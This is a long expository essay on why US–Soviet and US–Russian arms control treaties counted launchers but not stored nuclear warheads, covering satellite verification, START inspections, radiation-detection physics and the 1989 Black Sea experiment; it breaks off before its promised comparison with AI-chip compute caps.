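# Why stored nuclear warheads stayed outside treaty counts, and whether stored AI chips would do the same

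## How treaties counted launchers, and why satellites could check them

Between 1972 and 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed a series of arms control agreements that limited their long-range missiles, the silos and submarines that fire them, and their heavy bombers. None limited the total number of nuclear warheads that either country owned, and Anderson and McDonald (2017) point out in *Deter and Downsize* that none even set out a procedure for counting them. The agreements left out thousands of warheads in storage bunkers, partly because of what satellites can photograph and partly because of secrecy. Proposals for a compute cap, an agreed ceiling on the AI computing power that a party may hold or use, now raise the same question, since AI chips can also be stored in a warehouse.

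A warhead is the nuclear explosive device. A delivery vehicle is the missile or bomber that carries it to a target, and a launcher is the silo, submarine tube or mobile vehicle from which a missile takes off. A missile may carry several warheads, each inside a reentry vehicle, a hard cone that shields it from heat as it falls through the atmosphere. A deployed warhead is one on a missile, or one that a treaty rule attributes to a bomber. A stored (or nondeployed) warhead is an intact one kept in a bunker or depot as a spare, as a reserve or while it awaits dismantlement.

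### Where the warheads are

A warhead can go in and out of storage more than once. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of a 2005 National Academies study, describes the process. In the United States, workers at the Pantex plant in Amarillo, Texas, assemble the plutonium and uranium parts with high explosive and electronics. The finished warhead then goes to a military storage site, where it stays until a crew mounts it on a missile or moves it to a bomber base. It comes off again from time to time for maintenance on the warhead, the missile or the launcher. Other warheads stay in storage for years as spares, a source of parts or a reserve that could join the deployed force. At the end of its life, a warhead goes back to the plant, where technicians take it apart and store the nuclear components separately.

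The queue for that last step is long. *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) reports that an underground complex at Kirtland, near Albuquerque, holds by far the most weapons of any American site, and that most of them are retired and waiting to be dismantled at Pantex. Public details about Russia are scarce, but *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally at the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that Russia dismantles 50 to 200 retired warheads a year. At that pace, its present backlog would take between five and twenty years to clear.

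The table combines the 2026 update of that tally with the same group's country reports, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) and *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026). All the figures are estimates.

| Warheads, early 2026 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| On long-range missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 |
| At heavy bomber bases | 300 | 200 |
| At bases for short-range aircraft | 100 | none |
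| In storage, available to the military | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 |

By this count, about two thirds of each arsenal is in storage, but the true share is higher. The analysts count weapons at bomber bases as deployed because crews could load them quickly, though on an ordinary day those weapons are in bunkers too. Warheads on missiles, which the treaties came closest to counting, make up 27 per cent of the American total and 29 per cent of the Russian.

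### Why a launcher shows up from orbit

A missile silo is hard to hide because it is a concrete shaft tens of metres deep, with a heavy armoured lid, and it never moves. Builders have to dig for months, pour concrete, lay cable to a control post, put up a fence and cut a road wide enough for the long vehicle that brings the missile. A satellite that passes overhead every few days can photograph each stage, and if cloud spoils some of the pictures, it can photograph the site again on a later pass. Analysts who have studied one silo field can recognise the next by its spacing and equipment.

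Missile submarines move and are very hard to find at sea, but analysts can still count them without locating them all at once, by watching shipyards and ports over a long period and keeping a list. An American *Ohio*-class boat is about 170 metres long. Only a handful of shipyards in the world can build anything like it, and the work takes years. The finished submarine has to return to a port with special piers and cranes for handling its missiles. Its launch tubes are part of the hull, so an analyst who knows the class knows the number of tubes.

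Trucks that carry missiles are harder for satellites to count because they can drive into a forest. Under START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, a party therefore had to open the garage roofs at a base on request and leave its mobile launchers in the open for the other side's satellites to see.

By the late 1960s, according to Anderson and McDonald, both superpowers had satellite pictures good enough to identify bombers, missile submarines and land-based missiles and track their numbers. Diplomats gave this monitoring the deliberately bland name "national technical means", which refers to the satellites and other sensors that a state operates itself, without entering the other state's territory. The National Academies also include aerial photographs, intercepted communications, and chemical and radiation detectors on planes that patrol near a border. Private analysts now do similar monitoring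 with commercial satellite images. Kristensen and colleagues use them to follow work at Russian silos, submarine bases and air bases, and can also see construction and upgrades at warhead storage areas.

### The bargain of 1972

The Interim Agreement of May 1972 was the first to rely on this. It was half of SALT I, the package named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and the other half was a treaty limiting missile defences. The two governments promised not to start building any more fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. They allowed the United States up to 710 submarine launch tubes on 44 modern boats, and the Soviet Union up to 950 tubes on 62 boats. The agreement did not cover bombers.

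The parties mostly limited launchers rather than missiles because launchers were easier to verify. Satellites could count silos and tubes, but a missile could be hidden in any large shed. The same reasoning applied even more strongly to warheads, which are far smaller than missiles.

Under Article V of the agreement, each party would verify compliance with its own national technical means. Neither could interfere with the other's, so jamming or blinding a reconnaissance satellite became a breach. The article also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, except for existing practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so, but a new canopy over a silo site would have given the other side grounds for complaint.

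In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tolerate each other's satellite surveillance, which both were already conducting, and not to interfere with it. They did not agree to inspections, which entered nuclear arms control only with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The satellite commitments required little of either side, and they worked well enough for launchers that later treaties kept them.

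The ceiling's weakness was that it counted launchers, so a silo counted as one whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. American engineers had already begun to fit land-based missiles with three warheads, each with its own target, and Soviet engineers soon fitted theirs with more. Both arsenals grew quickly without either side breaking the ceiling.

### From launchers to warheads

Anderson and McDonald write that neither side would have accepted the intrusion of having its actual warheads counted at the time, so negotiators used a counting rule instead. For each type of missile, the parties agreed on a number of warheads, in line with the most it could deliver, and assigned that number to every deployed missile of that type. Multiplying launchers by the agreed number gave a warhead total without anyone having to inspect a warhead.

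START I went furthest with this. Its largest missile was the Soviet SS-18, which the treaty classed as "heavy". The Soviet Union had 308 of them in silos and undertook to cut the number by half, to 154. The treaty attributed ten warheads to each, so the heavy missiles stood for:

154 silos × 10 warheads = 1,540 warheads

The treaty set a separate limit of 1,540 attributed warheads for heavy missiles, under an overall ceiling of 6,000. An American analyst could check this limit by counting active silos in satellite photographs and multiplying by ten, the number of warheads attributed to each missile. If the photographs had shown 160 active silos, the Soviet Union would have been 60 warheads over the limit, whatever was inside the extra six silos.

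Fetter notes in *Stockpile declarations* that START I defines a warhead as "a unit of account used for counting", and that the US State Department said explicitly that the word never meant a physical object in the treaty. The drafters wrote "reentry vehicle" when they meant the object. A START I warhead total is therefore calculated from the number of launchers, counting a fixed number of warheads for each.

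Under START I, nearly every silo and submarine tube was "considered to contain" a missile until the owner destroyed the silo or tube by an agreed method. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (State Department, Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) describes the results. The United States retired its Peacekeeper missiles, but their empty silos still counted as deployed launchers. It also converted four submarines to other work, but their 96 tubes still counted even though they could no longer hold ballistic missiles. Some storage bunkers held both "deployed" and non-deployed submarine missiles, depending on how many tubes the navy had at sea and in port.

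American officials came to find this rule tiresome, but it erred on the side of caution. The other side only had to know whether a silo existed, not whether it was empty. To remove a silo from the count, a government had to destroy it and leave the wreckage visible to satellites for 90 days.

### Looking under the nose cone

A counting rule can still give too low a total, even with accurate satellite photographs, if a missile type carries more warheads than the agreed number. Flight tests gave some protection against this, because radars could track how many reentry vehicles a missile released, and no military would rely on a load it had never tested. START I added a direct check by allowing each side ten reentry vehicle inspections a year.

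An inspection went roughly as follows. The inspecting side gave notice and flew a team to an agreed point of entry, where the team named the missile base or submarine base it wanted to see. The host then had to keep the missiles at that base in place, so that it couldn't remove an overloaded one before the inspectors arrived. At the base, the inspectors chose one missile. The host's crew took off the nose shroud, either at the launcher or after moving the front section to a building set aside for viewing. The crew also covered the reentry vehicles, because their exact shape and fittings were secret, but the covers had to leave the number of vehicles clear. The inspectors then counted the covered objects. For an SS-18, they should have seen ten or fewer.

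Inspecting ten missiles a year, with the choice of missile made late, was a respectable deterrent to cheating on a scale that mattered, even in a force of many hundreds. Suppose one side had secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles, and the inspectors picked at random. The chance that all ten picks missed would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. One year of inspections would therefore have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile, and two years nearly 88 per cent. Cheating on one or two missiles would probably have gone unnoticed, but it would have gained very little.

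The inspectors did not learn whether the objects under the covers were nuclear warheads. They did not need to, because the inspections guarded only against too many objects, and a host country that put dummies on a missile would only have been disarming itself. Dummies would matter under a treaty that gave credit for presenting a warhead, for instance to dismantle it, but none of these treaties did.

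### What New START changed, and how it ended

The 2002 Moscow treaty limited each side to 2,200 "operationally deployed" warheads and, as Fetter remarks, had no verification provisions. New START, signed in 2010, restored verification and stopped assuming what each launcher contained. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

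For missiles, the 1,550 limit counted the warheads actually loaded. A missile with room for eight reentry vehicles that carried four counted as four warheads, and an empty silo counted as a non-deployed launcher with no warheads. Bombers kept an attribution rule of one warhead each. So that each side could check these counts, the parties gave every missile a unique identifier and had to notify each other whenever one went into or came out of a launcher, according to the Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation. Each side also reported how many warheads its missiles carried, and inspectors could pick a missile and compare its load with the reported number, again with covers over the warheads. The treaty allowed up to 18 inspections a year of all kinds, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026).

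New START's warhead count was more accurate than START I's but depended more on cooperation. Under START I, a government with satellites and a copy of the treaty could work out the other side's warhead total alone. Under New START, it could still count launchers alone, but it needed inspections and the other side's reports to know how many warheads each missile carried. It lost that information after inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and Russia suspended its part in the treaty's verification in 2023. Russia's last reported total, for 1 September 2022, was 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit.

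What followed was close to a natural experiment, since American satellites had not become any worse. In its January 2025 compliance report, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty limits on a large scale in 2024. It also said that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, and that the United States could not determine whether it had complied. Satellites could rule out a large build-up of launchers, but not a few extra warheads under the nose of a missile in a closed silo.

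New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for one more year. After the treaty expired, an American official, Christopher Yeaw, rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, Russia still said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast from the week of the expiry, mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal would have ended in August.

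In October Trump told the broadcaster Newsmax that he was negotiating cuts with Russia and China, but his remarks in Kommersant's *Трамп* gave no details. He then met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The three leaders declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way reduction talks, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that the declaration included no negotiating format or commitment to a new treaty. As of late November, all that remained was Russia's conditional promise, with no inspections or data exchange to back it.

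### The warheads beside the launcher

Even at its best, this system covered only launchers and the warheads counted on them. A satellite could show that a silo existed, the counting rule or the owner's report gave the number of warheads attributed to its missile, and an inspector could occasionally check that number with the warheads under a cover. The owner could have kept fifty more warheads, or five hundred, in a bunker a few kilometres away without changing the result of any of these steps or breaking any treaty. The National Academies reported in 2005 that there had been no agreed limit on strategic warheads in storage and no declaration of their number, and New START changed neither.

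Fetter makes a case for limiting launchers rather than warheads. Launchers are easier to count and harder to hide, and they matter more because they cost far more to build and maintain, and a warhead that cannot reach its target adds little to a country's power. A limit on launchers therefore indirectly limits how many warheads a country can use at one time. I find that persuasive as long as the missiles are fully loaded, because a spare warhead can only be added to a missile that has room for it. START I counted most missiles as fully loaded whether or not they were, so a government gained little by leaving room on them.

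Under New START, each warhead removed from a missile freed a place under the treaty's warhead ceiling, so many missiles carried fewer warheads than they could hold. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads each and have room for eight. Stored warheads could fill the empty places. Knox estimates that the United States could deploy as many as 3,500 warheads this way within a few years, about twice the present number. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent. Arming bombers would take hours or days, loading the submarines would take months, and loading all the land-based missiles would take several years. The treaty's 800-launcher limit was meant to restrain this kind of sudden expansion. It restricted how many extra launchers either side could keep,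 but not the number of empty places on missiles already in their silos.

China's recent build-up, which no treaty covers, shows the limits of observation from outside. The Pentagon judged in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, think some of those missiles may carry nuclear warheads during exercises, but say this is unconfirmed. They believe that the great majority of China's roughly 620 warheads are in storage.

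The uncertainty is greatest for weapons the treaties never covered. Russia's short-range nuclear weapons have never been under a warhead limit, and as far as outsiders can tell, all of them are in storage. For several years the American government has estimated that there are between 1,000 and 2,000 of them. While the data exchange lasted, it had an exact figure for Russia's deployed strategic warheads.

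## Why nothing outside a bunker shows how many warheads are in it

A typical warhead bunker is an earth-covered concrete vault with a heavy door at one end. According to the National Academies, it may hold from a few weapons to two dozen. A central storage facility may have several dozen of these bunkers, or one large structure divided into bays. The earth and concrete limit the damage if the high explosive in a weapon goes off by accident, and protect the weapons from attack. Fences, patrol roads and guard posts surround the area.

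An overhead camera can record nearly all of this, but very little of it depends on how many weapons are inside. A site with 36 bunkers would hold 108 weapons at three per bunker and 864 at 24 per bunker. Its fences and mounds would look the same either way, and could look the same if the bunkers were empty. The National Academies noted in 2005 that many places where the two countries had once stored warheads were empty or used for other purposes after the previous decade's cuts.

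### Photographs of the sites

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the Soviet warhead storage site at Malaya Sazanka, in the Far East, as early as 1958. *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (Handler, 1999) reproduces declassified pictures from Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, which ran through the 1960s into the early 1970s. They show eight central storage sites, from Mozhaysk near Moscow to Malaya Sazanka, and others beside the plants that produced the weapons. By 1999 anyone with an internet connection could also look at American sites, including the storage area at Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire, which was still visible after the base closed.

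Handler wanted to know whether Russia's bunkers had room for more than 3,000 additional warheads that might come off missiles under START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect. He needed to know how many weapons were already in storage and how many the sites could hold, but he could not determine either from the photographs. He had to rely on officials' remarks, press reports and private estimates, and he warned that much of this information was imprecise, unofficial or contradictory.

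The evidence on crowding suggests how loosely a site's capacity matched the number of warheads in it. In 1992 Sergei Zelentsov, the general in charge of Russia's warhead storage, reportedly said that every facility was full. One group of Russian analysts estimated that sites in rear areas held 135 to 220 per cent of their apparent capacity, and another estimated 118 to 207 per cent. By the first estimate, a site built for 500 weapons would have held between 675 and 1,100. Handler concluded that Russia should have enough space if it had dismantled at least 2,000 warheads a year since 1991 or 1992, but said there was some doubt whether it had.

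His pictures were decades old. American officials had newer and sharper ones, but their estimates of the Russian total were still uncertain by thousands of warheads.

To count the weapons as they went in, an analyst would have to keep a running total of every delivery and removal since the site opened. A gap of a few days between satellite photographs matters little for a silo, but a crew can load a warhead onto a truck during that gap, or under cloud. A photograph of a closed truck at a bunker door also does not show whether it is delivering one weapon, several or a box of spare parts. *Everything Counts* (Pomper, Alberque and colleagues, 2022), a study of how a treaty might control short-range weapons, lists the small size and mobility of warheads among the main obstacles to tracking them, even with the owner's cooperation.

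Belarus is a recent example. The American Defense Intelligence Agency reported in 2025 that Russia was renovating a nuclear storage site there, according to the Congressional Research Service. The number of weapons came from the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, who said in 2024 that Russia had sent "several dozen".

### What a warhead emits

Warheads are radioactive, so a sensor might detect them even when they are out of sight. In the late 1980s a group of American and Soviet physicists calculated how far away this would work. Real designs were secret, so Fetter, Frolov and colleagues (1990), in *Detecting Nuclear Warheads*, invented four simple ones, each a set of nested shells. The core is a hollow ball of either plutonium (4 kilograms) or highly enriched uranium (12 kilograms). It is surrounded by 2 centimetres of beryllium, which reflects neutrons back into the core, then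 3 centimetres of a heavy metal called a tamper, then 10 centimetres of high explosive and a thin aluminium case. The tamper is either tungsten or depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, so the two cores and two tampers give four designs.

The plutonium models are about 42 centimetres across and weigh about 130 kilograms. They represent only the fission bomb that sets off a modern thermonuclear warhead, and leave out the second stage. The physicists wanted a range of radiation outputs with a reasonable lower bound, not realistic designs, and they deliberately made the uranium and tungsten model hard to detect. They doubted that either country had a warhead that was as hard to detect, but accepted that someone could probably design one.

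Two kinds of radiation travel far enough to be useful for detection: gamma rays, which are like X-rays but usually more energetic, and neutrons. The neutrons come mostly from spontaneous fission, in which a heavy nucleus splits without anything striking it. How often this happens depends on the isotope, the version of an element with a particular number of neutrons in its nucleus. Plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb makers want, splits rarely. Plutonium-240, which reactors produce along with it, splits far more often and releases about 910,000 neutrons per kilogram per second. It makes up only 6 per cent of weapon-grade plutonium, but the appendix *Fissile Materials and Weapon Design* (1990) attributes 97 per cent of the neutrons to it.

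Weapon-grade plutonium emits about 56,000 neutrons per kilogram per second, and weapon-grade uranium emits 1.6. Four kilograms of plutonium therefore emit about 224,000 a second. Some of these split other nuclei, which releases more neutrons, so about 400,000 a second leave the surface of the model warhead. With a uranium core and a tungsten tamper, 30 a second leave the surface. A depleted-uranium tamper raises this to 1,400, because its 79 kilograms of uranium also emit neutrons, though few per kilogram.

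### How far the signal carries

Neutrons spread out in all directions, so at a distance of r metres they are spread over a sphere with an area of 4πr² square metres. The number crossing each square metre falls with the square of the distance: at 2 metres it is a quarter of what it was at 1 metre, and at 10 metres it is a hundredth. Meanwhile cosmic rays produce a steady background of neutrons, about 50 per square metre per second at sea level. If a warhead emits S neutrons a second and the background is b, and the detector responds equally well to both, the two are equal when:

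S / (4πr²) = b, so r = √(S / 4πb)

For a plutonium warhead this gives:

r = √(400,000 / (4π × 50)) = √637 ≈ 25 metres

The same calculation for the uranium and tungsten model gives a distance of about 20 centimetres, which is inside the warhead's case, so even a detector pressed against the case would register more neutrons from the sky than from the warhead.

A reconnaissance satellite might pass 300 kilometres overhead. At that distance, even through a vacuum, the flux from a plutonium warhead would be:

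400,000 / (4π × 300,000²) ≈ 0.00000035 neutrons per square metre per second

A one-square-metre detector on the satellite would receive one neutron from the warhead about every 33 days, and the satellite would be overhead for only a few minutes at a time. The bunker would have to hold some 140 million plutonium warheads to match even the sea-level background, and the background is higher at altitude.

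The atmosphere makes detection from space much harder. A fission neutron travels about 250 metres through air, on average, before it is absorbed, which is why Fetter and colleagues use their formula only up to about 100 metres. The air above a bunker is equivalent to roughly eight kilometres of air at sea-level density, so almost none of the neutrons would reach space. Almost no gamma rays would either, since one of typical energy travels about 120 metres before it scatters.

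Closer to the ground, a detector can pick up a signal weaker than the background if it counts for long enough, because the background's random fluctuations average out and a small steady excess begins to show. Fetter and colleagues required the excess to be five times the typical fluctuation, so chance alone would cause a false alarm fewer than three times in ten million. The table gives the resulting ranges in metres as pairs, first for a hand-held detector of about 10 kilograms and then for a transportable one of about 100 kilograms.

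| Core and tamper | Neutrons per second | Neutron range, 1 minute | Neutron range, 1 hour | Gamma-ray range, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, tungsten | 30 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.4–0.9 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Uranium, depleted uranium | 1,400 | 0.9–2 | 2–6 | 20–40 |
| Plutonium, tungsten | 400,000 | 15–40 | 40–110 | 1–4 |
| Plutonium, depleted uranium | 400,000 | 15–40 | 40–110 | 15–30 |

Counting for longer adds little range, because the range grows only with the fourth root of the counting time. Doubling the range takes sixteen times as long. Extending it from 110 metres to a kilometre would take most of a year, even if the air absorbed nothing and the background never changed. Fetter and colleagues call their figures theoretical maxima for these models and detectors, since in many places the background is neither constant nor well known.

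The gamma-ray figures are less certain than the neutron figures and mostly err on the low side. If the uranium came partly from recycled reactor fuel, it would contain traces of uranium-232, whose decay produces very penetrating gamma rays that a detector could pick up tens of metres away. A depleted-uranium case would also make a warhead easier to detect. Neither would make a warhead detectable beyond the bunker's immediate surroundings.

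Detecting a warhead is also easier than counting warheads. Because of the inverse-square law, one warhead 10 metres from a detector produces the same reading as four warheads 20 metres away. Some American warheads contain purer plutonium with half the usual share of plutonium-240, so two of these warheads emit roughly as many neutrons as one ordinary warhead. An observer outside a bunker would not know where the weapons stood, what they contained or how much of their radiation the walls had stopped. A reading might therefore show that something radioactive was inside but fit very different numbers of weapons.

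### Shielding

All these ranges assume that there is only air between the warhead and the detector. Fetter and colleagues calculate that a government would have to cut the neutron flux by a factor of about 600 to hide a plutonium warhead from an inspector holding a small detector one metre away for one minute. A blanket of lithium hydride 20 centimetres thick would do this, because the hydrogen slows the neutrons and the lithium then absorbs them. The blanket would weigh at least 300 kilograms, more than twice as much as the model warhead. Hiding the warhead from the larger detector for ten minutes would take a blanket weighing at least a tonne. If the warhead had a depleted-uranium tamper, the government would also need 600 to 1,200 kilograms of tungsten to stop the gamma rays.

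Fetter and colleagues consider shielding impractical for most deployed weapons because few missiles could carry so much extra weight. They point out that an owner could instead keep warheads in shielded boxes or rooms during an inspection. A concrete floor can easily bear a tonne of lithium hydride. Many bunkers would need little added shielding, because concrete and damp soil also contain hydrogen, and a thick layer of either stops most gamma rays. The concrete and soil are there because of the risk of explosions, but they also shield the contents from a detector outside.

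An owner could also remove the plutonium-240 from the plutonium. It would have to be reduced by a factor of 400 to 4,000, which Fetter and colleagues thought laser separation could do for one to several million dollars per warhead. That might be worth the expense for a weapon on a missile, but it would be a waste of money for one already shielded by a metre of earth.

An inspector can also fire neutrons at an object to split any uranium or plutonium inside it, then detect the neutrons that come back. This helps most with the uranium model, which emits little radiation on its own. With the strongest portable neutron source that Fetter and colleagues considered, or with a pulsed one, the range is 2 to 16 metres, depending on the method and the counting time. An X-ray picture can reveal a dense core or the dense shielding around it, but the source and detector have to be on opposite sides of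 the object. Both methods work only close to the weapon.

A passive detector can miss nuclear material from even a few metres away if the material emits little enough radiation. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) recounts a case in which customs officers flagged a shipping container as high-risk and screened it, but their equipment missed the uranium inside.

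### The Black Sea experiment

Before 1989, no government had knowingly let outsiders test these calculations on a real weapon. The first such test grew out of a dispute over nuclear cruise missiles on ships, which the Soviet Union wanted to limit. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990) reports that the American government replied that the missiles were small and could be made, stored and deployed too inconspicuously for anyone to verify a limit. Soviet scientists disagreed among themselves about the physics. One institute director claimed that detectors could find warheads from kilometres away, and Roald Sagdeev, who led the Soviet side of the warhead study, wanted to prove him wrong.

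Cochran (2011), in a talk also titled *The Black Sea Experiment*, describes how he arranged the test for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation. Mikhail Gorbachev reportedly ordered the navy to provide the warhead despite strong objections from one of the country's chief weapon designers. On 5 July 1989 the cruiser *Slava* lay at anchor off Yalta. The navy had left a missile in only one of the ship's 16 cruise missile launch tubes, and the Soviet hosts told the visitors which one.

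The American team put a germanium detector directly on the tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Germanium detectors measure the energy of each gamma ray precisely enough to identify the isotope that emitted it. The hosts had allowed ten minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit, but the scientists added a few periods they called calibration and collected about 24 minutes of data. The spectrum showed clear signs of uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the essential ingredients of a bomb.

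The same detector's count rate fell quickly with distance. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 counts a second on the loaded tube and 36 on the empty tube beside it, about 3 metres from the warhead. On the deck, roughly 30 metres away, the rate was 11, nearly all of it background. The ship's steel was slightly radioactive, and the background varied by a factor of two over 30 metres, which limited the reliable range of a simple count to between 2 and 5 metres. A larger detector or a longer count would not have extended that range. With a perfectly even background, a ten-minute count might have detected the warhead at 13 to 20 metres. Identifying the isotopes by the energies of their gamma rays worked up to about 4 metres above the tube.

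Two of the Soviet instruments did not detect the warhead. One was a large gamma-ray detector on a truck, which a transport vessel carried past the cruiser. The Americans concluded from its results that it had detected the *Slava* but not the warhead. The other, a gamma-ray telescope, stayed on shore. Its operators said it had located the warhead from about 12 metres a few days earlier, when the ship was in port, but at Yalta the ship was anchored much too far out.

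The best result came from a neutron detector with an area of 2.5 square metres, which Soviet scientists had built and mounted in a helicopter that flew slowly along the side of the ship. The team (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) divided the *Slava* into ten sections and set a detection threshold for each. On a pass at about 30 metres, the detector recorded 6.9 counts a second above background from the section with the missile, against a threshold of 2.5. At about 76 metres it recorded 2.9, just above the threshold of 2.7. On the closer pass another section also slightly exceeded its threshold, 2.33 against 2.32, although the Soviet navy said there was no other nuclear weapon on board. The designers claimed a range of 100 to 150 metres for the system, a distance at which a single warhead adds no more than a tenth to the natural background.

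Belyaev and colleagues list American warships on which the helicopter system had detected nuclear weapons in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979, including the aircraft carrier *America*. Some months after the experiment, Cochran visited the institute that had built the system. The builders told him that the crews could count unshielded warheads in launchers on deck to within one. The crews could also detect bombs stored below deck on an aircraft carrier, but could not tell how many there were. No published measurements support the builders' account, but it fits the physics. It is also the nearest thing in the record to a test of whether weapons in a storage room can be counted from outside, and the crews could not count them at close range.

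Warheads in a land bunker would be even harder to detect. Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues explain that the *Slava*'s warhead was easy to detect because its launcher was unshielded and in the open above the deck. The scientists also knew where to look. A helicopter can legally fly close to a warship on the open sea, but it can't hover 76 metres from a bunker in another country without that country's permission, and even then earth and concrete would be in the way. Belyaev and colleagues did not address concealment. The scientists from both countries agreed afterwards that shielded warheads would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to find with such instruments.

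In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships. Both navies did so within about two years, without a treaty or joint verification. The American weapons went into what Bush had called "central storage areas", and the Soviet ones also went ashore, some to be destroyed. This made nuclear war at sea less likely, but it also moved weapons from ships, where the helicopter could sometimes count them, to places where neither side could count them from outside.

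### Plus or minus 5,000

In 2005 the National Academies reported that the uncertainty in official American estimates of Russia's stockpile might be as large as "plus or minus 5,000" weapons. Most of the uncertainty was about short-range weapons, which the Academies thought might make up more than half of the Russian total. At two dozen to a bunker, 5,000 weapons would fit in about 210 bunkers, or six sites with 36 bunkers each. The Academies also thought it reasonable to assume that each country had already identified the other's storage sites.

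Later estimates are narrower. The last official American figure for all Russian nuclear weapons was 4,000 to 6,500, in 2012, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Proceedings* (2023). In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, gave partial figures of about 2,600 strategic warheads, deployed and stored, and "up to 2,000" short-range weapons, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

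Part of the improvement came from a smaller arsenal, which left less room for error. Governments also have sources other than observing bunkers from outside, such as intercepted messages, defectors and agents, and these may explain more of the improvement. Outsiders cannot tell how good those sources are, because there has never been a declared total to compare the estimates with. The official estimate for the short-range weapons that caused most of the doubt in 2005 still ranges from 1,000 to 2,000.

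## Why governments kept the bunkers closed to inspectors

No treaty let American and Soviet inspectors count the warheads in a storage bunker, though someone inside could have counted the containers within minutes. From 1988 the inspectors regularly visited each other's missile bases, so letting a rival's officers onto a military site was no longer strange. Governments had several reasons for keeping the bunkers closed, some much better than others.

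### What the owners wanted to protect

Pomper and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states guard few secrets as closely as the design, materials and capabilities of their warheads. A foreign officer with a radiation detector could learn some of these secrets. The American team on the *Slava* identified the materials inside the warhead, and better measurements might also show the amount of each and how the parts fitted together.

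START I dealt with a simpler form of this problem by letting the host cover the reentry vehicles, but covers are less useful in a bunker. A missile has room for only a few reentry vehicles, all under one nose shroud, whereas a storage site may also hold conventional bombs, spare parts and empty containers. Fetter points out that inspectors would eventually need to know that the declared warheads were real and that the other objects were not warheads. They would therefore have to open or measure things the owner had never declared. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021), in *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, add that features of the sites themselves, such as their security systems, are also secret.

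A list of storage sites would also tell an enemy where to aim. The National Academies considered this a weak argument for the United States and Russia, because each had probably found the other's sites already and depots matter less in a war than deployed forces. They were more concerned about declaring the location of every weapon. A government that thought it could destroy them all might be tempted to strike first, and its rival might fire early for fear of this. Still, the Academies saw little danger of this between the United States and Russia, since both keep submarines at sea that no first strike could reliably destroy. Secrecy makes more sense for a country with a small arsenal, and Fetter's examples are China, Israel, and Britain and France during the Cold War.

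Governments also had other reasons for keeping some sites secret. Acton and colleagues suggest that Russia may think uncertainty about its short-range warheads helps to deter NATO. Outsiders cannot tell, for example, whether recently renovated storage buildings in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, hold warheads. The United States reportedly keeps nuclear bombs at six air bases in Europe. It has never confirmed where they are, partly to avoid drawing attention to weapons that most people in the host countries oppose. This keeps the subject out of local politics, though it probably hides little from Russian intelligence.

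Planners also wanted to keep a reserve in case relations got worse, and a limit on stored warheads would have restricted it. When the first President Bush took nuclear cruise missiles off American ships in 1991, civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on keeping a significant share of the warheads in storage, according to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*. The United States decided to retire them only after a policy review in 2010. Pomper and colleagues found that most Russian short-range nuclear weapons had specific missions, as a backup to newer conventional missiles, and that the Russian military, especially the navy, would be reluctant to bargain them away.

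Finally, many strategists thought that launchers mattered more than stored warheads. They worried most about a surprise attack, and a warhead in a depot could not take part in one. Anderson and McDonald write that "it is delivery vehicles rather than stockpiles that deter", because an opponent can see the bombers and submarines but has to guess how many weapons they carry. They conclude that future treaties should leave delivery vehicles alone and reduce total stockpiles, perhaps by 20 per cent every ten years, since countries can more easily spare stored warheads. The belief that led negotiators to start with launchers can therefore also support opening the bunkers, since a government loses little by declaring warheads that add little to its country's strength. That belief is also hard to reconcile with the wish for a reserve.

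### Missiles without their warheads

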